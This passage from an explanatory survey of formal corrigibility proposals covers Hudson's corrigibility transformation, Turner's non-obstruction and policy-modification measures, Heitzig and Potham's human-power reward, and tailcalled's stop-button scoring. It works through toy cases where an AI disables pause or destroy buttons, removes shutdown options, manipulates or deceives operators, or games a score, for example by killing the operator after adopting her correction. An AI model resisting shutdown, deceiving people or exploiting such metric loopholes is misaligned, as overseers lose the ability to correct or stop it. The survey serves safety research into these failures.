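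For this to work, the agent must be *myopic*, meaning it cares only about the reward for the action it is choosing now. It can still plan ahead, since the predicted value covers the whole day. But if it also wanted tomorrow's rewards, it would have a reason to resist a shutdown today. Myopia alone is not enough, because a myopic crane rewarded with the ordinary predicted value, without the right to refuse, would get 5 points for loading and 9 for unplugging the button, so it would unplug the button.

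Myopia also lets the designer give the reward after the agent has chosen an action but before the agent carries it out. By then, the agent can no longer gain by tampering with its predictions. Under the 2015 form of utility indifference, an agent could gain by convincing itself, just before a shutdown, that its future utility would be very high.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same if requests stopped having any effect. The main theorem is that the transformed goal meets this definition whenever the original goal places no value on its survival for its own sake. The transformed goal also performs as well as the original until the first request arrives, provided the world doesn't otherwise react to which goal the agent has. The abstract of a later version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that no other corrigible goal performs better, and that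 the agent has an incentive to let people override an action halfway through.

### The gridworld experiments

In the first experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal, and each tile had a 90 per cent chance of shutting it down. One tile stood for a legitimate shutdown request and the other for an illegitimate one. The agent could disable each tile with a button, but was supposed to disable only the illegitimate one. Hudson trained five kinds of agent 64 times each.

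With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted the legitimate shutdown in 89 per cent of runs, about as often as the tile sent a request. The ordinary agent did so in 6 per cent, and an agent with a large reward for shutting down in 9 per cent. Another agent, which could not reject requests, learned to prevent them instead. When only the legitimate tile was active, it pushed the button that disables that tile in 80 per cent of runs.

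In the second experiment, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. If they picked an unripe fruit under supervision, they usually got a request to switch to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted a request in 95 to 98 per cent of test runs, depending on the amount of fruit, and almost never rejected one. The ordinary agents accepted one in about 5 per cent of test runs and rejected one in nearly all the others. Agents that could not refuse requests avoided supervised fruit. Agents with a large reward for accepting did nearly as well as the transformed ones where fruit was plentiful, but accepted a request in only 74 per cent of test runs where it was scarce. They also often passed over a ripe fruit next to them to look for a supervised one, because of the familiar incentive to provoke a correction.

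These results show that small networks can learn the transformed goal. Hudson says there is no guarantee yet that training will always reach it.

### Where the transformation stops helping

Hudson notes that the new reward doesn't penalise actions that block requests at no loss to the agent, so designers must ensure that disrupting the request channel causes the agent a large loss. Holtman needed the same precaution. The agent could even raise the predicted value by taking the button apart for a useful spare part. The definition would still count the agent's goal as corrigible, because the agent wouldn't be doing this to avoid a request.

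The agent must also be able to refuse requests without penalty. Suppose the operator cuts the power whenever the crane ignores her. The predicted value of rejecting a request then includes the power cut, and the crane can raise that value by persuading her not to ask. Holtman's second factory had the same problem, and the behavior again passes the formal test, because the crane would act the same way if her requests had no effect. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* concedes that an agent still has reason to resist corrections made outside the designated channels. Hudson expects this to matter less if the agent believes people will try those channels first.

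An extension covers agents that build other agents. The first agent can also reject requests sent to its creations, and it receives a large penalty for any action that creates an incorrigible agent. This assumes a known list of such actions. Hudson calls the model stylised and says it needs a better account of where one agent ends and another begins.

One reader objected that the method assumes an agent judges actions only by their consequences, while a language model may reason differently. Hudson expected training to discourage other ways of reasoning and suggested training against them explicitly if it didn't, but wasn't sure this would be robust. The reader also doubted that models end up pursuing their reward. Hudson replied that if they don't, they have less reason to resist correction, and the new reward still reinforces accepting requests at every step.

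Both designs rely on the principal to notice that something is wrong. *Corrigibility Transformation* warns that an agent may do permanent damage before anyone sends a request, and that people may not know what to change if they no longer understand its work. It also relies on the original goal to meet two of Carey and Everitt's requirements, keeping the principal informed and making shutdown safe.

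Indifference removes an agent's reason to resist correction without giving it a reason to help. Suppose the crane AI notices that the cable to its stop button is fraying. Mending it would take ten minutes and mean loading one fewer container. Under either design, the AI expects the same reward whether or not the operator can stop it, so it keeps loading. It also has no reason to tell her about the cable, or about anything else that might make her want to press the button.

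## Requiring that no goal becomes harder for the principal to reach

Indifference designs adjust the AI's motives. In 2020 Turner proposed looking at the operator's situation instead. He calls an AI *non-obstructive* if, for every goal the operator might have, she can do at least as well with the AI on as with it off. This definition applies even if the AI has no stop button and no goal of its own.

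### The definition

An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals S if, for every goal P in S,

V_P(on, pol(P), π) ≥ V_P(off, pol(P)).

- P is a goal the principal might have, written as a value function over final outcomes.
- S is the set of goals the rule protects. Turner leaves out silly ones such as "nobody ever switches on an AI", which every AI obstructs.
- π is the AI's policy. It is the same for every P, because only the principal knows which goal she has.
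- pol is a function that takes a goal and returns what she would do if she had it. If P is "paint the walls blue", pol(P) is her best plan for getting blue walls.
- V_P is the value she can expect to achieve, measured by P. Turner calls this her *attainable utility* for P.

For each goal, we compare how well the principal would do with the AI on and with it off if she had that goal and tried to achieve it. Turner would make the comparison over a reasonable period, such as a year, and ignore tiny losses. Strictly, the rule should also hold at every later point while the AI is running.

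The rule covers manipulation because the function pol includes the principal's skills and weaknesses. Turner considers an AI manipulative if it steers someone towards a certain action regardless of what she wants. Suppose a shopper asks an AI for advice and ends up with blue shoes no matter which shoes she would have liked. Her attainable utility then falls for every goal that blue shoes serve badly, so the AI breaks the rule, and no separate definition of manipulation is needed.

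### Pancakes, donuts and dogs

Turner illustrates the rule with a small game. The human first decides whether to switch the AI on. If she leaves it off, she can choose donuts or dogs. If she switches it on, the AI chooses pancakes, donuts or dogs, and the game ends.

Suppose everyone values her favourite at 10. The pancake lover values donuts at 4 and dogs at 1, the donut lover values pancakes at 4 and dogs at 1, and the dog lover values donuts at 4 and pancakes at 1.

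| What happens | Pancake lover | Donut lover | Dog lover | Whom the AI obstructs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI off, she chooses | 4 | 10 | 10 | |
| AI picks pancakes | 10 | 4 | 1 | Donut lover, dog lover |
| AI picks donuts | 4 | 10 | 4 | Dog lover |
| AI picks dogs | 1 | 1 | 10 | Pancake lover, donut lover |
| AI asks, then obeys | 10 | 10 | 10 | Nobody |

In Turner's game, the AI cannot ask the principal what her goal is, and once she has switched it on, her goal cannot affect the outcome. Each of the AI's three policies therefore makes some goal harder for her to reach. The last row adds a move in which she names her goal. In Turner's general version, she names a goal at every turn and the AI takes the best action for it, given what she will do herself. An AI can also meet the requirement without learning her goal, for example by giving her a lot of money and shutting down.

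### Passing without being correctable

Turner argues that non-obstruction is what people really want from corrigibility, and that being able to correct an AI is one way to get it. But an AI can have either property without the other. Suppose an AI greatly increases everyone's ability to get what they want and then leaves them alone, but nobody can modify it. It is non-obstructive and, as Turner says, "literally incorrigible". And an AI that lets people correct it may act so fast that they lose a great deal before they can correct it.

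An AI that serves every goal but cannot be corrected is therefore a counterexample to using non-obstruction as a corrigibility score. Turner accepts this counterexample. In his model, the value function contains everything the human cares about, so she loses nothing by being unable to correct such an AI. He adds that in practice people could hardly be sure that an AI was non-obstructive for a wide range of goals, so they would also want to be able to correct it. This is a good reason to keep a separate test for whether the AI can be corrected. Carey and Everitt later proved a theorem that relates non-obstruction to their own conditions for human control.

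One reader thought corrigibility offers more than non-obstruction because people can keep correcting a slow AI until it actively helps them. Turner agreed that something like this holds, but said it may depend on how intelligent the people are and which goals they have.

### What would happen with the AI off

The comparison depends on the baseline, and some baselines give absurd results. Suppose a second AI is about to kill everyone. If the first AI were off, attainable utility would be close to zero for almost any goal, so the first AI passes even if it kills everyone itself. Conversely, a well-meaning AI can fail if it sets off a nuclear bomb through a chain of accidents that nobody could have foreseen.

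Turner replies that the rule describes an AI's actual effects, not its intentions. This answers the accident case, since the AI did leave people worse off, and a separate rule could cover whether it was trying not to. The reply is less convincing in the case of the killer, whose act no one would accept as harmless just because a second killer was on the way.

Another reader pointed out that this comparison is circular. If the AI failed to start, many people would reboot it or switch on a similar one. The "off" case then contains an almost identical AI, whose own "off" case contains another. The comparison ends only when people give up, so after many rounds the baseline represents only those stubborn enough to keep rebooting.

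Turner answered both problems by proposing a reasonable baseline: what people could achieve by their own efforts in, say, a month, without switching on other AIs. This removes the circularity, but someone now has to choose the period, and that choice can determine whether an AI passes. If the second killer is due in six weeks, an AI that kills everyone today fails when the period is a month, but may pass when it is a year if the goals concern how things stand at the end.

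The baseline can also get worse gradually. Turner imagines people switching on one AI after another to maximise clicks on advertisements, each leaving them slightly less able to pursue their own goals. If they then add a weak but friendly AI, it passes the test because it is no worse than the world it joins. He would instead compare it with an earlier baseline, such as the early twenty-first century. Joe Collman, a reader, doubted in a detailed response that anyone could cleanly define a world without powerful optimisers, since improved humans might become powerful optimisers.

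### Collman's objection

Collman's main objection is to the words "every goal". Suppose S contains a hundred goals. One policy raises the principal's prospects for the first goal by 1 point and leaves the rest unchanged, (+1, 0, ..., 0). Another lowers her prospects for the first goal by 1 point and raises them by 10 points for each of the others, (−1, +10, ..., +10). The rule allows the first policy and forbids the second, even though the second raises her total by 989 points.

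This requirement matters most if people would make a serious mistake without the AI. In Collman's example, they would accidentally turn the world into a paradise for lovers of 1980s hairstyles and regret it forever. Attainable utility for the hairstyle lovers' goal is then extremely high with the AI off, and a non-obstructive AI must not reduce it. If the AI warned people in time, they would choose something broader, and attainable utility for that goal would fall. The AI may therefore have to lock in a slightly improved version of the mistake while people are still heading for it, because it knows they would later prefer something else.

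The rule can also forbid the AI from telling people something useful. Suppose that goals P and Q look the same to the operator today, so she would follow the same plan for either. That plan achieves everything possible for Q but only 40 per cent of what is possible for P. The AI knows a second plan that is 99 per cent as good for Q and much better for P. Since the operator doesn't yet know which goal she has, she would like to hear about this second plan. But hearing about it would probably lower her result for Q by 1 per cent, so the rule forbids the AI from mentioning it.

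Turner expected people's prospects without the AI to be less uneven than Collman did. But he agreed that the rule protects any extreme peaks in those prospects, and that it is possible to do better.

Collman showed that choosing a pol that assumes a highly competent operator, who would not make such mistakes, creates a different problem. The AI would then need only keep things safe for someone that competent, so it could pass while leaving the real operator in a situation where a small mistake would be disastrous. But if pol describes a person who makes mistakes, the AI has to protect the results of those mistakes. Collman first suggested a baseline in which people know everything the AI knows, but concluded that it had the same defect, because the real people don't have that knowledge.

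He applied this even to the AI that hands out money and shuts down. Turner had said that such an AI helps both someone with goal P and someone with the opposite goal, −P. But suppose the second person plans with software that contains a hidden absolute-value function, which removes the minus sign. With more money, she works harder for the opposite of what she wants. A helpful AI would tell her to wait and fix the bug, but the delay might leave the first person worse off.

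### A margin of 2 per cent

Turner and Collman agreed on a patch: for every goal in S, attainable utility with the AI on must be at least, say, 98 per cent of what it would be with the AI off. This allows the AI to tell the operator about the plan that is 99 per cent as good for Q, and to give humanity time to think. Collman guesses that a few thousand years of reflection might reduce attainable utility quite a lot, but by less than 2 per cent.

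The patch needs a fixed scale for each goal's values. Suppose a goal's value falls from 100 to 99, a 1 per cent loss that is within the margin. Subtracting 90 from every value leaves the ranking of all outcomes and gambles unchanged, but the fall is now from 10 to 9, a 10 per cent loss that breaks the rule. A tester could fix the scale by setting the worst outcome for each goal at 0 and the best at 1. Losses can also add up. If each of 35 AIs reduces attainable utility by 2 per cent, and each test starts from the world the last AI left behind, less than half remains at the end. Collman wanted a way to calculate the right margin for a given S, but had none. He would not mind whether it was 0.01 or 0.001 per cent, but thought a margin of 80 per cent would mean that something strange was going on.

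Turner's more general reply was that he had never proposed choosing an AI's policy by this rule. He compared the rule to Kepler's laws, which are not a method for getting to the Moon. Nobody can write down pol for a real person, and if people pursue their goals badly enough, even a perfectly correctable AI will not save them. This is a fair defence of what he claimed, but anyone who uses the rule as a test that an AI must pass has to specify pol, and then Collman's dilemma applies in full.

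### Adding up the goals

A score can avoid the (−1, +10, ..., +10) problem by summing over the goals instead of protecting each one. Collman suggested this at first, then decided that it looked nothing like corrigibility. Heitzig and Potham (2025) developed such a score in detail in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Their AI tries to increase people's power to achieve whatever they might want, and never tries to learn what they actually want. It needs a model of how people would act under each possible goal, which pol provides in Turner's formula.

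A goal in this model is an event, such as "the ship leaves full". V(g) is the probability that a person brings about goal g if she has it, given what the robot and everyone else will do. Her power, in bits, is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. If she can choose with certainty between two goals, she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, and with eight goals she has 3 bits. The robot's reward at each moment is

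U = −(Σ 2^(−ξW))^η,

where the sum runs over all people. The robot then favours actions that lead to a high total of U over time, with later moments counting slightly less. Harms's formula also covers many possible values, but it measures what the principal's own actions contribute.

In the breakfast game, the human has 1 bit of power with the AI off, none if the AI picks pancakes for her, and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits if it asks and obeys. An AI that offers her pancakes, donuts and waffles but makes dogs impossible also gives her 1.58 bits, more than she has with the AI off. But a dog lover can no longer get what she wants, so Turner's rule would reject this AI.

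### Why the formula has this shape

The exponent ζ makes reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, two goals that are certain to succeed add up to 2, or 1 bit, while four goals that each have a 50% chance of success add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, or 0 bits. The logarithm makes power additive across unrelated areas, so someone with 1 bit in each of two such areas has 2 bits altogether.

The parameter ξ protects people who have little power. Suppose two crane operators have 1 bit each, and ξ = 1. The sum in the reward is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away the first operator's last choice, her term rises to 1, and the sum stays above 1 no matter how much power the robot gives the second operator. A larger sum means a lower reward, so the robot never gains by this trade.

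With three operators, the protection fails. The sum starts at 1.5, and it falls, raising the reward, if the robot takes the last choice from one operator and raises each of the others from two options to more than four. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the general condition: no gain to *k* other people who start with 1 bit each can justify the loss as long as *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one operator against gains to a thousand others, ξ would have to be almost 10. The score also treats all people alike, so an operator's loss of her last choice counts the same even if she is the only one authorised to stop the crane.

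The parameter η discourages the robot from sacrificing power now for power later, or the reverse. The robot also maximises softly, usually picking high-scoring actions but sometimes picking others. Heitzig and Potham chose soft maximisation because their measure may miss some important part of power, and a strict maximiser might push that part to an extreme.

The 2026 version derives most of these functions from axioms, such as the requirement that a goal nobody can reach adds nothing to a person's power. It also adds a parameter that makes the robot averse to uncertainty. The authors say they chose the formula for V(g) itself partly for simplicity, because the axioms left several forms open.

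### What the robot does in small worlds

Some of the resulting behaviour is attractive. The robot avoids offering very long menus to an operator who sometimes picks the wrong item, because she gains little from them. If her accuracy is β = 2, where 0 means choosing at random, she picks the right item 88 per cent of the time from two options, 60 per cent from six and 28 per cent from twenty. With ζ = 2, her power is greatest with six options, so the robot offers six.

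The robot also asks for confirmation before it obeys an order. If the operator is fairly patient and presses the wrong button one time in ten, the robot asks her to confirm twice in the 2025 version and once in the 2026 version, which also counts the time that a successful round of confirmations takes.

The 2025 version makes the robot keep people informed about its own behaviour by having it assume that a person expects the worst action it has not ruled out. Suppose a person wants either task A or task B, and there are two buttons. If the robot labels the buttons, committing itself to do A for one and B for the other, she can get either task by pressing carefully, and the scores for her two goals add up to nearly 2. If it does A whichever button she presses, they add up to 1. If it secretly plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't label them, she can only guess, and they add up to ½.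 The robot therefore labels the buttons, because that gives the highest total.

Heitzig and Potham also trained a robot in a gridworld where a locked door separated a person from part of the map. The robot's reward counted every open square as a possible goal for her, and nobody told the robot which square she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and stepped out of her way. This shows that the reward can produce useful help in a tiny world with one simulated person. The world had no stop button, so the experiment did not test whether the robot would accept correction.

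### The pause button and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham analysed correction theoretically, in a world where the robot can disable either of two buttons. One button pauses the robot and the other destroys it permanently. Each working button increases the operator's power by giving her another option, but pressing either one deprives her of the robot's help.

Suppose that a crane AI lets her achieve 100 goals, and without it she could achieve only *x*. At each step there is a 1 per cent chance that she wants it paused. A moment from now counts 0.99 times as much as the present. With one person and ξη = 1, the robot tries to keep 1 divided by her number of goals low. Without any working button this is 1/100 = 0.01 at every step. With a pause button it averages

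0.9901/101 + 0.0099/(*x* + 1).

If *x* is 60, the result is 0.00997, so the robot leaves the pause button working. If *x* is 40, the result is 0.01004, so it disables the button. The table adds a 0.1 per cent chance at each step that she wants to destroy it.

| Goals she can achieve without the robot | Pause button | Destroy button |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Disabled | Disabled |
| 60 | Works | Disabled |
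| 95 | Works | Works |

If the destroy button has a 1 per cent chance of being pressed, the robot disables it in all three cases. The button adds one goal to about a hundred, but after a single press she loses the robot's help for ever.

Heitzig and Potham say that the robot disables both buttons only if *x* is about 1 or less, which would be rare. But the equation behind this figure mistakenly leaves out the chance that the operator destroys the robot while it is running. Including that chance raises the limit to about 49. The 2026 version gives no figure and says that the robot will usually disable the destroy button, but will leave the pause button working unless presses are too likely or the robot's help is worth too much.

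So a more useful robot is less willing to let anyone stop it. This is a serious counterexample because the highest-scoring policy breaks the second of the 2015 conditions, that the AI has no reason to prevent people from pressing the stop button. The paper's reply is that the robot resists only when this increases human power overall, so it isn't clear that people should object. But the robot estimates that increase itself, and people most need a stop button when its estimate is wrong.

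### False beliefs and other limits

The same score can reward deception. In another of the 2025 examples, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each achieves her goal with probability ¾. If only one does, she succeeds with probability ⅓ and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each succeeds with probability ⅙. Each person therefore does better by choosing the opposite of what she expects the other to choose.

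If both people have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other doesn't, which gives the robot a reward of −(9 + 1) = −10 when ζ = 2 and the other parameters are 1. If the robot can make each believe that the other will refuse, both cooperate, and the reward rises to about −3.6. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot expects them to do, but they have not tested it.

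The robot can also gain power for itself without aiming to. In one example, it opens boxes of switches, and most of the switches have labels that only a robot can read. It hands over the ones people can use and keeps the rest, because passing on useless switches would delay the next box. It also uses the switches it kept if the next box won't open until it does.

This approach depends on the robot's model of the world and of the people in it. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce a convenient but inaccurate model, in which the robot's actions empower people when in reality they don't. They call for independent attempts to break the approach, and for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings. To keep people from depending on the robot too much, they suggest making it plan as if it might at any time start acting at random or working to reduce human power.

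## Measuring how much the principal can change the AI's policy

Heitzig and Potham's robot tries to increase people's power over the world, and it may disable its own off switch to do so. Turner has also proposed measuring only people's power over the AI itself, in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (drafted in 2020, published in 2021). His measure is roughly the number of different policies the principal could install in the AI, reduced if her corrections sometimes fail.

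### Mutual information and channel capacity

The measure is in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the crane operator is equally likely to choose any of four loading plans, an onlooker needs two such questions to find out which she chose, so he starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. In general, the uncertainty about a choice is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the options, where *p* is the probability of each option.

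*Mutual information* is how much seeing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. If the crane always adopts the operator's plan, an onlooker can tell from the crane what she chose. His uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 0, so the mutual information between her choice and the crane's plan is 2 bits. If the crane follows the same plan whatever she chooses, he learns nothing about her choice from watching it, and the mutual information is 0.

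This number also depends on how often she chooses each plan. If she chooses the first plan 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time, the mutual information is only 0.24 bits, even though the crane is just as obedient. *Channel capacity* removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any pattern of choices could produce, which here is 2 bits.

Turner took the idea from research on *empowerment*. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes it as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what it later senses. The paper opens with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no wine in the house, because a corkscrew gives them an extra option. Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it, and an empowerment of 0 means the agent has no influence it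 can perceive.

### The two-player game

In Turner's version, the channel runs from the human's policy to the AI's policy. He models the two as players in a game. On each turn:

1. The human and the AI each take the action that their policy prescribes in the current state.
2. A *transition function* determines the next state from the current state and the two actions.
3. A *policy-modification function* determines each player's next policy from their current policy, the state and the two actions.

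These functions are part of the environment, and neither player controls them. For the crane, the policy-modification function might describe a control terminal wired so that if the operator enters a new program while the terminal is on, the crane runs that program from the next turn. The function applies to the human too, so the AI's actions can also change her policy.

The AI's score at time *t*, looking ahead to a later time *n*, is

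max over *p* of I(π_H at time *t*; π_AI at time *n*), given the current state and the AI's current policy.

Here I is mutual information, π_H is the human's policy and π_AI is the AI's. The maximum is over all probability distributions *p* on the human policies that are "cognitively accessible", meaning that the human could think of them and carry them out.

Suppose the principal has four accessible policies, and each installs a different policy in the crane. The score is then 2 bits. Now suppose half of all corrections fail, and the crane visibly carries on with its old program, which is not one of the four. An onlooker learns exactly what the principal wanted half the time and is left with 2 bits of uncertainty otherwise. The average remaining uncertainty is 1 bit, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. In general, with *K* policies and a failure rate of *q*, the score is (1 − *q*) log₂ *K*. If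 the old program is one of the four, an onlooker can't tell a failed correction from a successful request for that program, and the score falls further, to about 0.81 bits.

The score compares policies, so imitating the human doesn't raise it. An AI that jumps left whenever the human jumps left scores 0 if she can't change this rule, even though it may look responsive. The score also depends on things outside the AI's control. If she can change only one bit of its policy per turn, the score starts low and rises as *n* gets later. If the AI is somewhere she can't reach, the score is 0 however willing the AI is to accept corrections.

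### Painting the wall

Turner's example is a room with walls that can be blue or red. The human can *attempt* to paint them a colour or *determine* to do so, and she can install a new policy in the AI through a terminal. The AI can do nothing, switch the terminal on or off, try to persuade her to choose a colour, manipulate her with a given chance of success, or force a colour. Force and successful manipulation override both her painting and her attempt to change the AI's policy.

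Suppose the terminal offers four policies, and she has one chance to install one of them.

| What the AI does | What happens to her correction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It succeeds | 2 bits |
| Persuades her to choose red | It succeeds if she makes it | 2 bits |
| Manipulates her, with a 50% chance of success | It fails half the time | 1 bit |
| Manipulates her, with a 90% chance of success | It fails nine times in ten | 0.2 bits |
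| Forces red | It always fails | 0 bits |

Only the AI's action matters on the first turn, so the AI can also switch off the terminal before the principal can use it, which again gives a score of 0.

The AI can persuade the principal not to change its policy without lowering the score. The score is a maximum over the policies accessible to her, which include ignoring the AI's arguments, even if she never does so. Turner thinks of honest persuasion as giving people true and unfiltered information, so that what they do still depends on what they want. Manipulation, as he also described it in his work on non-obstruction, produces the same action whatever they want.

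In this toy world, the rules state which actions override the human. One reader objected that in a real application, someone would first have to define manipulation, and a capable AI would look for whatever the definition left out. Turner replied that he had skipped such practical problems because he was proposing a measurement. The objection still matters to anyone calculating the score for a real AI, because a form of manipulation missing from the model won't lower the score.

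### Opposite, fatal and trivial corrections

Suppose the crane always installs the opposite of the policy the operator asks for. If she asks it to work fast, it works slowly, and if she asks for the north berth, it goes to the south one. Each of her four requests still leads to a different policy, so the score remains 2 bits. Turner noticed this himself and added that whether an AI could behave this way depends on the policy-modification function.

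*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general form of this result for the mutual information between a person's goal and the outcome. In its smallest example, the person has one of two goals and achieves it 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise, she ends up with the same failure whichever goal she had. The mutual information is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the interface so that each goal leads to the other's outcome, the mutual information is still 0.9 bits, but she never gets what she wants. If she works out the swap, she can get round it by asking for the other goal, but she might never work out a random scrambling of millions of policies.

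Turner gives a more extreme case, in which the AI kills the human just before it adopts the correction she asked for. Four different requests still produce four different policies, so this AI scores 2 bits, the same as if it had left her alive. If it had killed her before she could make her request, it would have scored 0. The formula doesn't account for harm to the person who makes the correction, which Turner suggests might be a separate consideration.

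The score also counts differences that nobody cares about. A crane in a tropical port might have ten settings for how to load in the snow, each with two options, which give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different policies. If the operator can change only these settings, the crane scores 10 bits. A crane that lets her choose between loading, waiting, lowering the load and shutting down scores only 2 bits.

The reader tailcalled argued in comments on *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* that an AI maximising the score would have a reason to offer trivial changes first, such as a change to its behaviour in the snow. An important change might stop it from looking for more ways to let people change it. Turner saw a related problem, that an AI could get the highest possible score while persuading people to change only what it does in situations that never arise. He noted that this stops working if people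 can install every possible policy, because steering them towards a few would then lower the score.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worked through a similar case for ordinary empowerment. A robot can give a person three turns of control over either seven useless switches or the route to four goals. With the switches, she has eight options per turn, because she can flip any one of them or none, so her empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. With the route, she can reach one of the four goals on any of the three turns, or reach none, which makes 13 outcomes, so her empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore gives her the switches, and she achieves none of her goals.

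They also simulated 1,000 random environments, where every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had swapped the outcomes, to compare empowerment with how much the outcome reveals about the person's goal. Even here, the two measures ranked the same state best out of 50 in only 57.8 per cent of environments.

### Which human policies count

In tailcalled's next counterexample, the AI locks the human in a box with a computer that gives her full control over the AI's policy, but the computer needs a password. Suppose the computer offers 1,024 policies and the password is ten random lowercase letters. If the accessible human policies include typing the right password and then choosing any of the 1,024, the AI scores 10 bits. But if she doesn't know the password, her first guess has about a 1 in 141 trillion chance of being right.

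The natural repair is to exclude policies that she has no realistic way of finding. Testing whether she could carry out a policy would not exclude them, because she can type any ten letters, including the right ones, even though she doesn't know which ten to type. tailcalled thought that such cases should be excluded but that this would be difficult.

The maximum can also depend on human policies that nobody would choose. tailcalled imagined an AI that obeys anyone who first enters its torture chamber. If the human could enter and then ask for any of four policies, the formula allows all the probability to be placed on her doing so, which gives the AI a score of 2 bits.

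Another reader suggested replacing the list of accessible policies with a sliding scale, on which a policy counts for less the harder it is for a person to find and switch to. This would lower the scores of the password box and the torture chamber, and presumably of the AI that kills its operator. The same reader wanted to give more weight to changes people might want. Suppose there are 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. An AI that lets people choose freely among the good ones scores about 100 bits, but one that offers only the bad ones scores about 166. Weighting the policies would fix this, but someone would then have to specify what people might want, which Turner's formula doesn't require. The reader thought non-obstruction captured what people care about much better.

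### Choosing the time step

The formula needs a value for *n*. Before the formula can be used in an AI's objective, tailcalled pointed out, someone must choose a value or add up the scores for several values. Suppose the operator makes a correction at the start of a ten-hour shift, again with four policies to choose from.

| What the crane does | Score at hour 1 | Score at hour 10 | Sum over ten hours |
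|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the correction at once and keeps it | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Ignores it until hour 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Adopts it at once but drops it at hour 10 | 2 | 0 | 18 |

If *n* is ten hours, a crane that ignores the principal for nine hours gets the maximum score. Adding up the scores fixes this, but a crane that kills her and then keeps her correction all day would still score 20.

The designer must also decide which of the human's policies count. Turner's formula uses only her policy at the start, but people remember things and change their minds. tailcalled suggested that the score might instead be a sum over time, but was not satisfied with either option. Suppose each hour we measure how much her current policy can change what the crane does an hour later, and add up the ten results. The crane that kills her after the first correction now scores 2 bits, while the one that leaves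 her alive scores 20.

But this sum gives the crane a reason to refuse shutdown. Suppose one of the four policies is a permanent shutdown, and she wants it in the first hour. If the crane lets her choose shutdown, it scores 2 bits and then nothing afterwards, because she can no longer change its policy. If it offers only the other three policies, it scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits every hour, or 15.8 bits in total. A crane that maximises the sum therefore removes the shutdown option. This is a version of tailcalled's worry about important changes. It also violates the first of the 2015 conditions, that the AI shuts down when someone presses the button.

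### Turner's own verdict

Turner concluded that his measure was a "cool formal quantity to have in the toolkit" but "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against". He wrote that a maximal score would not be enough to give people the kinds of corrigibility they want. In reply to tailcalled, he called the measure only a "shard" of corrigibility.

He also said that the score is hard to measure. A crane that distinguishes only 20 situations, with three possible actions in each, has 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) possible policies. Calculating the score requires knowing which of these the operator could install, and how reliably.

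A score near 0 is more informative than a high one because it means nothing the operator could think of doing would change the AI's policy much. But it doesn't show whether the AI caused this. In the three-state world, where the human automatically corrects the agent to A unless it disables correction, the score is 0 even if the agent allows correction, because the human has no choice to make.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

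Turner's game has only one human. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested what happens when an assistant maximises one person's empowerment while another person is present. Their small gridworlds contain a *user*, whom the assistant is supposed to help, and a *bystander*. Each person gets a reward for reaching her own goal, and one person's reward never reduces the other's. The assistant cannot see either goal. It estimates the user's empowerment by simulating random moves, so it measures the mutual information for those moves rather than the full channel capacity.

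Yang and colleagues first used four example grids and four ways of measuring the user's influence, including the number of squares she could reach. In one grid, under all four measures, the assistant blocked a hallway with a box and left the bystander with less influence.

They then generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They compared assistants that maximise the user's empowerment with others that infer her goal and help her reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acts at random.

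| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants harmed the bystander by standing on her goal, and others by narrowing a passage and standing in it. One left her trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there. The assistants that inferred goals used freezing the most, and Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because they treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment estimate already assumes that the bystander moves at random, which gives the assistant less reason to freeze her.

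These percentages don't show how often this would happen elsewhere. The program that generates the layouts hems the user in with boxes and keeps the remaining boxes out of the bystander's way, so the bystander often has more to lose. The problem isn't limited to empowerment, though, since the assistants that inferred goals did at least as much harm in every row.

In a separate set of 110 layouts, maximising the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in about half of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

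The experiment doesn't test Turner's score directly, because nobody in these grids could correct the assistant. But the score has the same weakness if the designer calculates it for only one of several people in charge. Suppose the crane operator can install any of four policies, but her manager replaces half of her corrections with a fifth policy, the firm's standard program. The operator's score is 1 bit, and it rises to 2 bits if the crane blocks the manager's terminal.

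## Scoring what the AI would do if people wanted to stop it

tailcalled, who came up with several of the counterexamples to Turner's measure, proposed a different formula in *Stop button* (2021). It scores an AI in two hypothetical worlds. The AI earns points for stopping in the world where somebody tries to stop it, and for doing its task in the world where nobody ever tries to.

### Two hypothetical worlds

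The formula is

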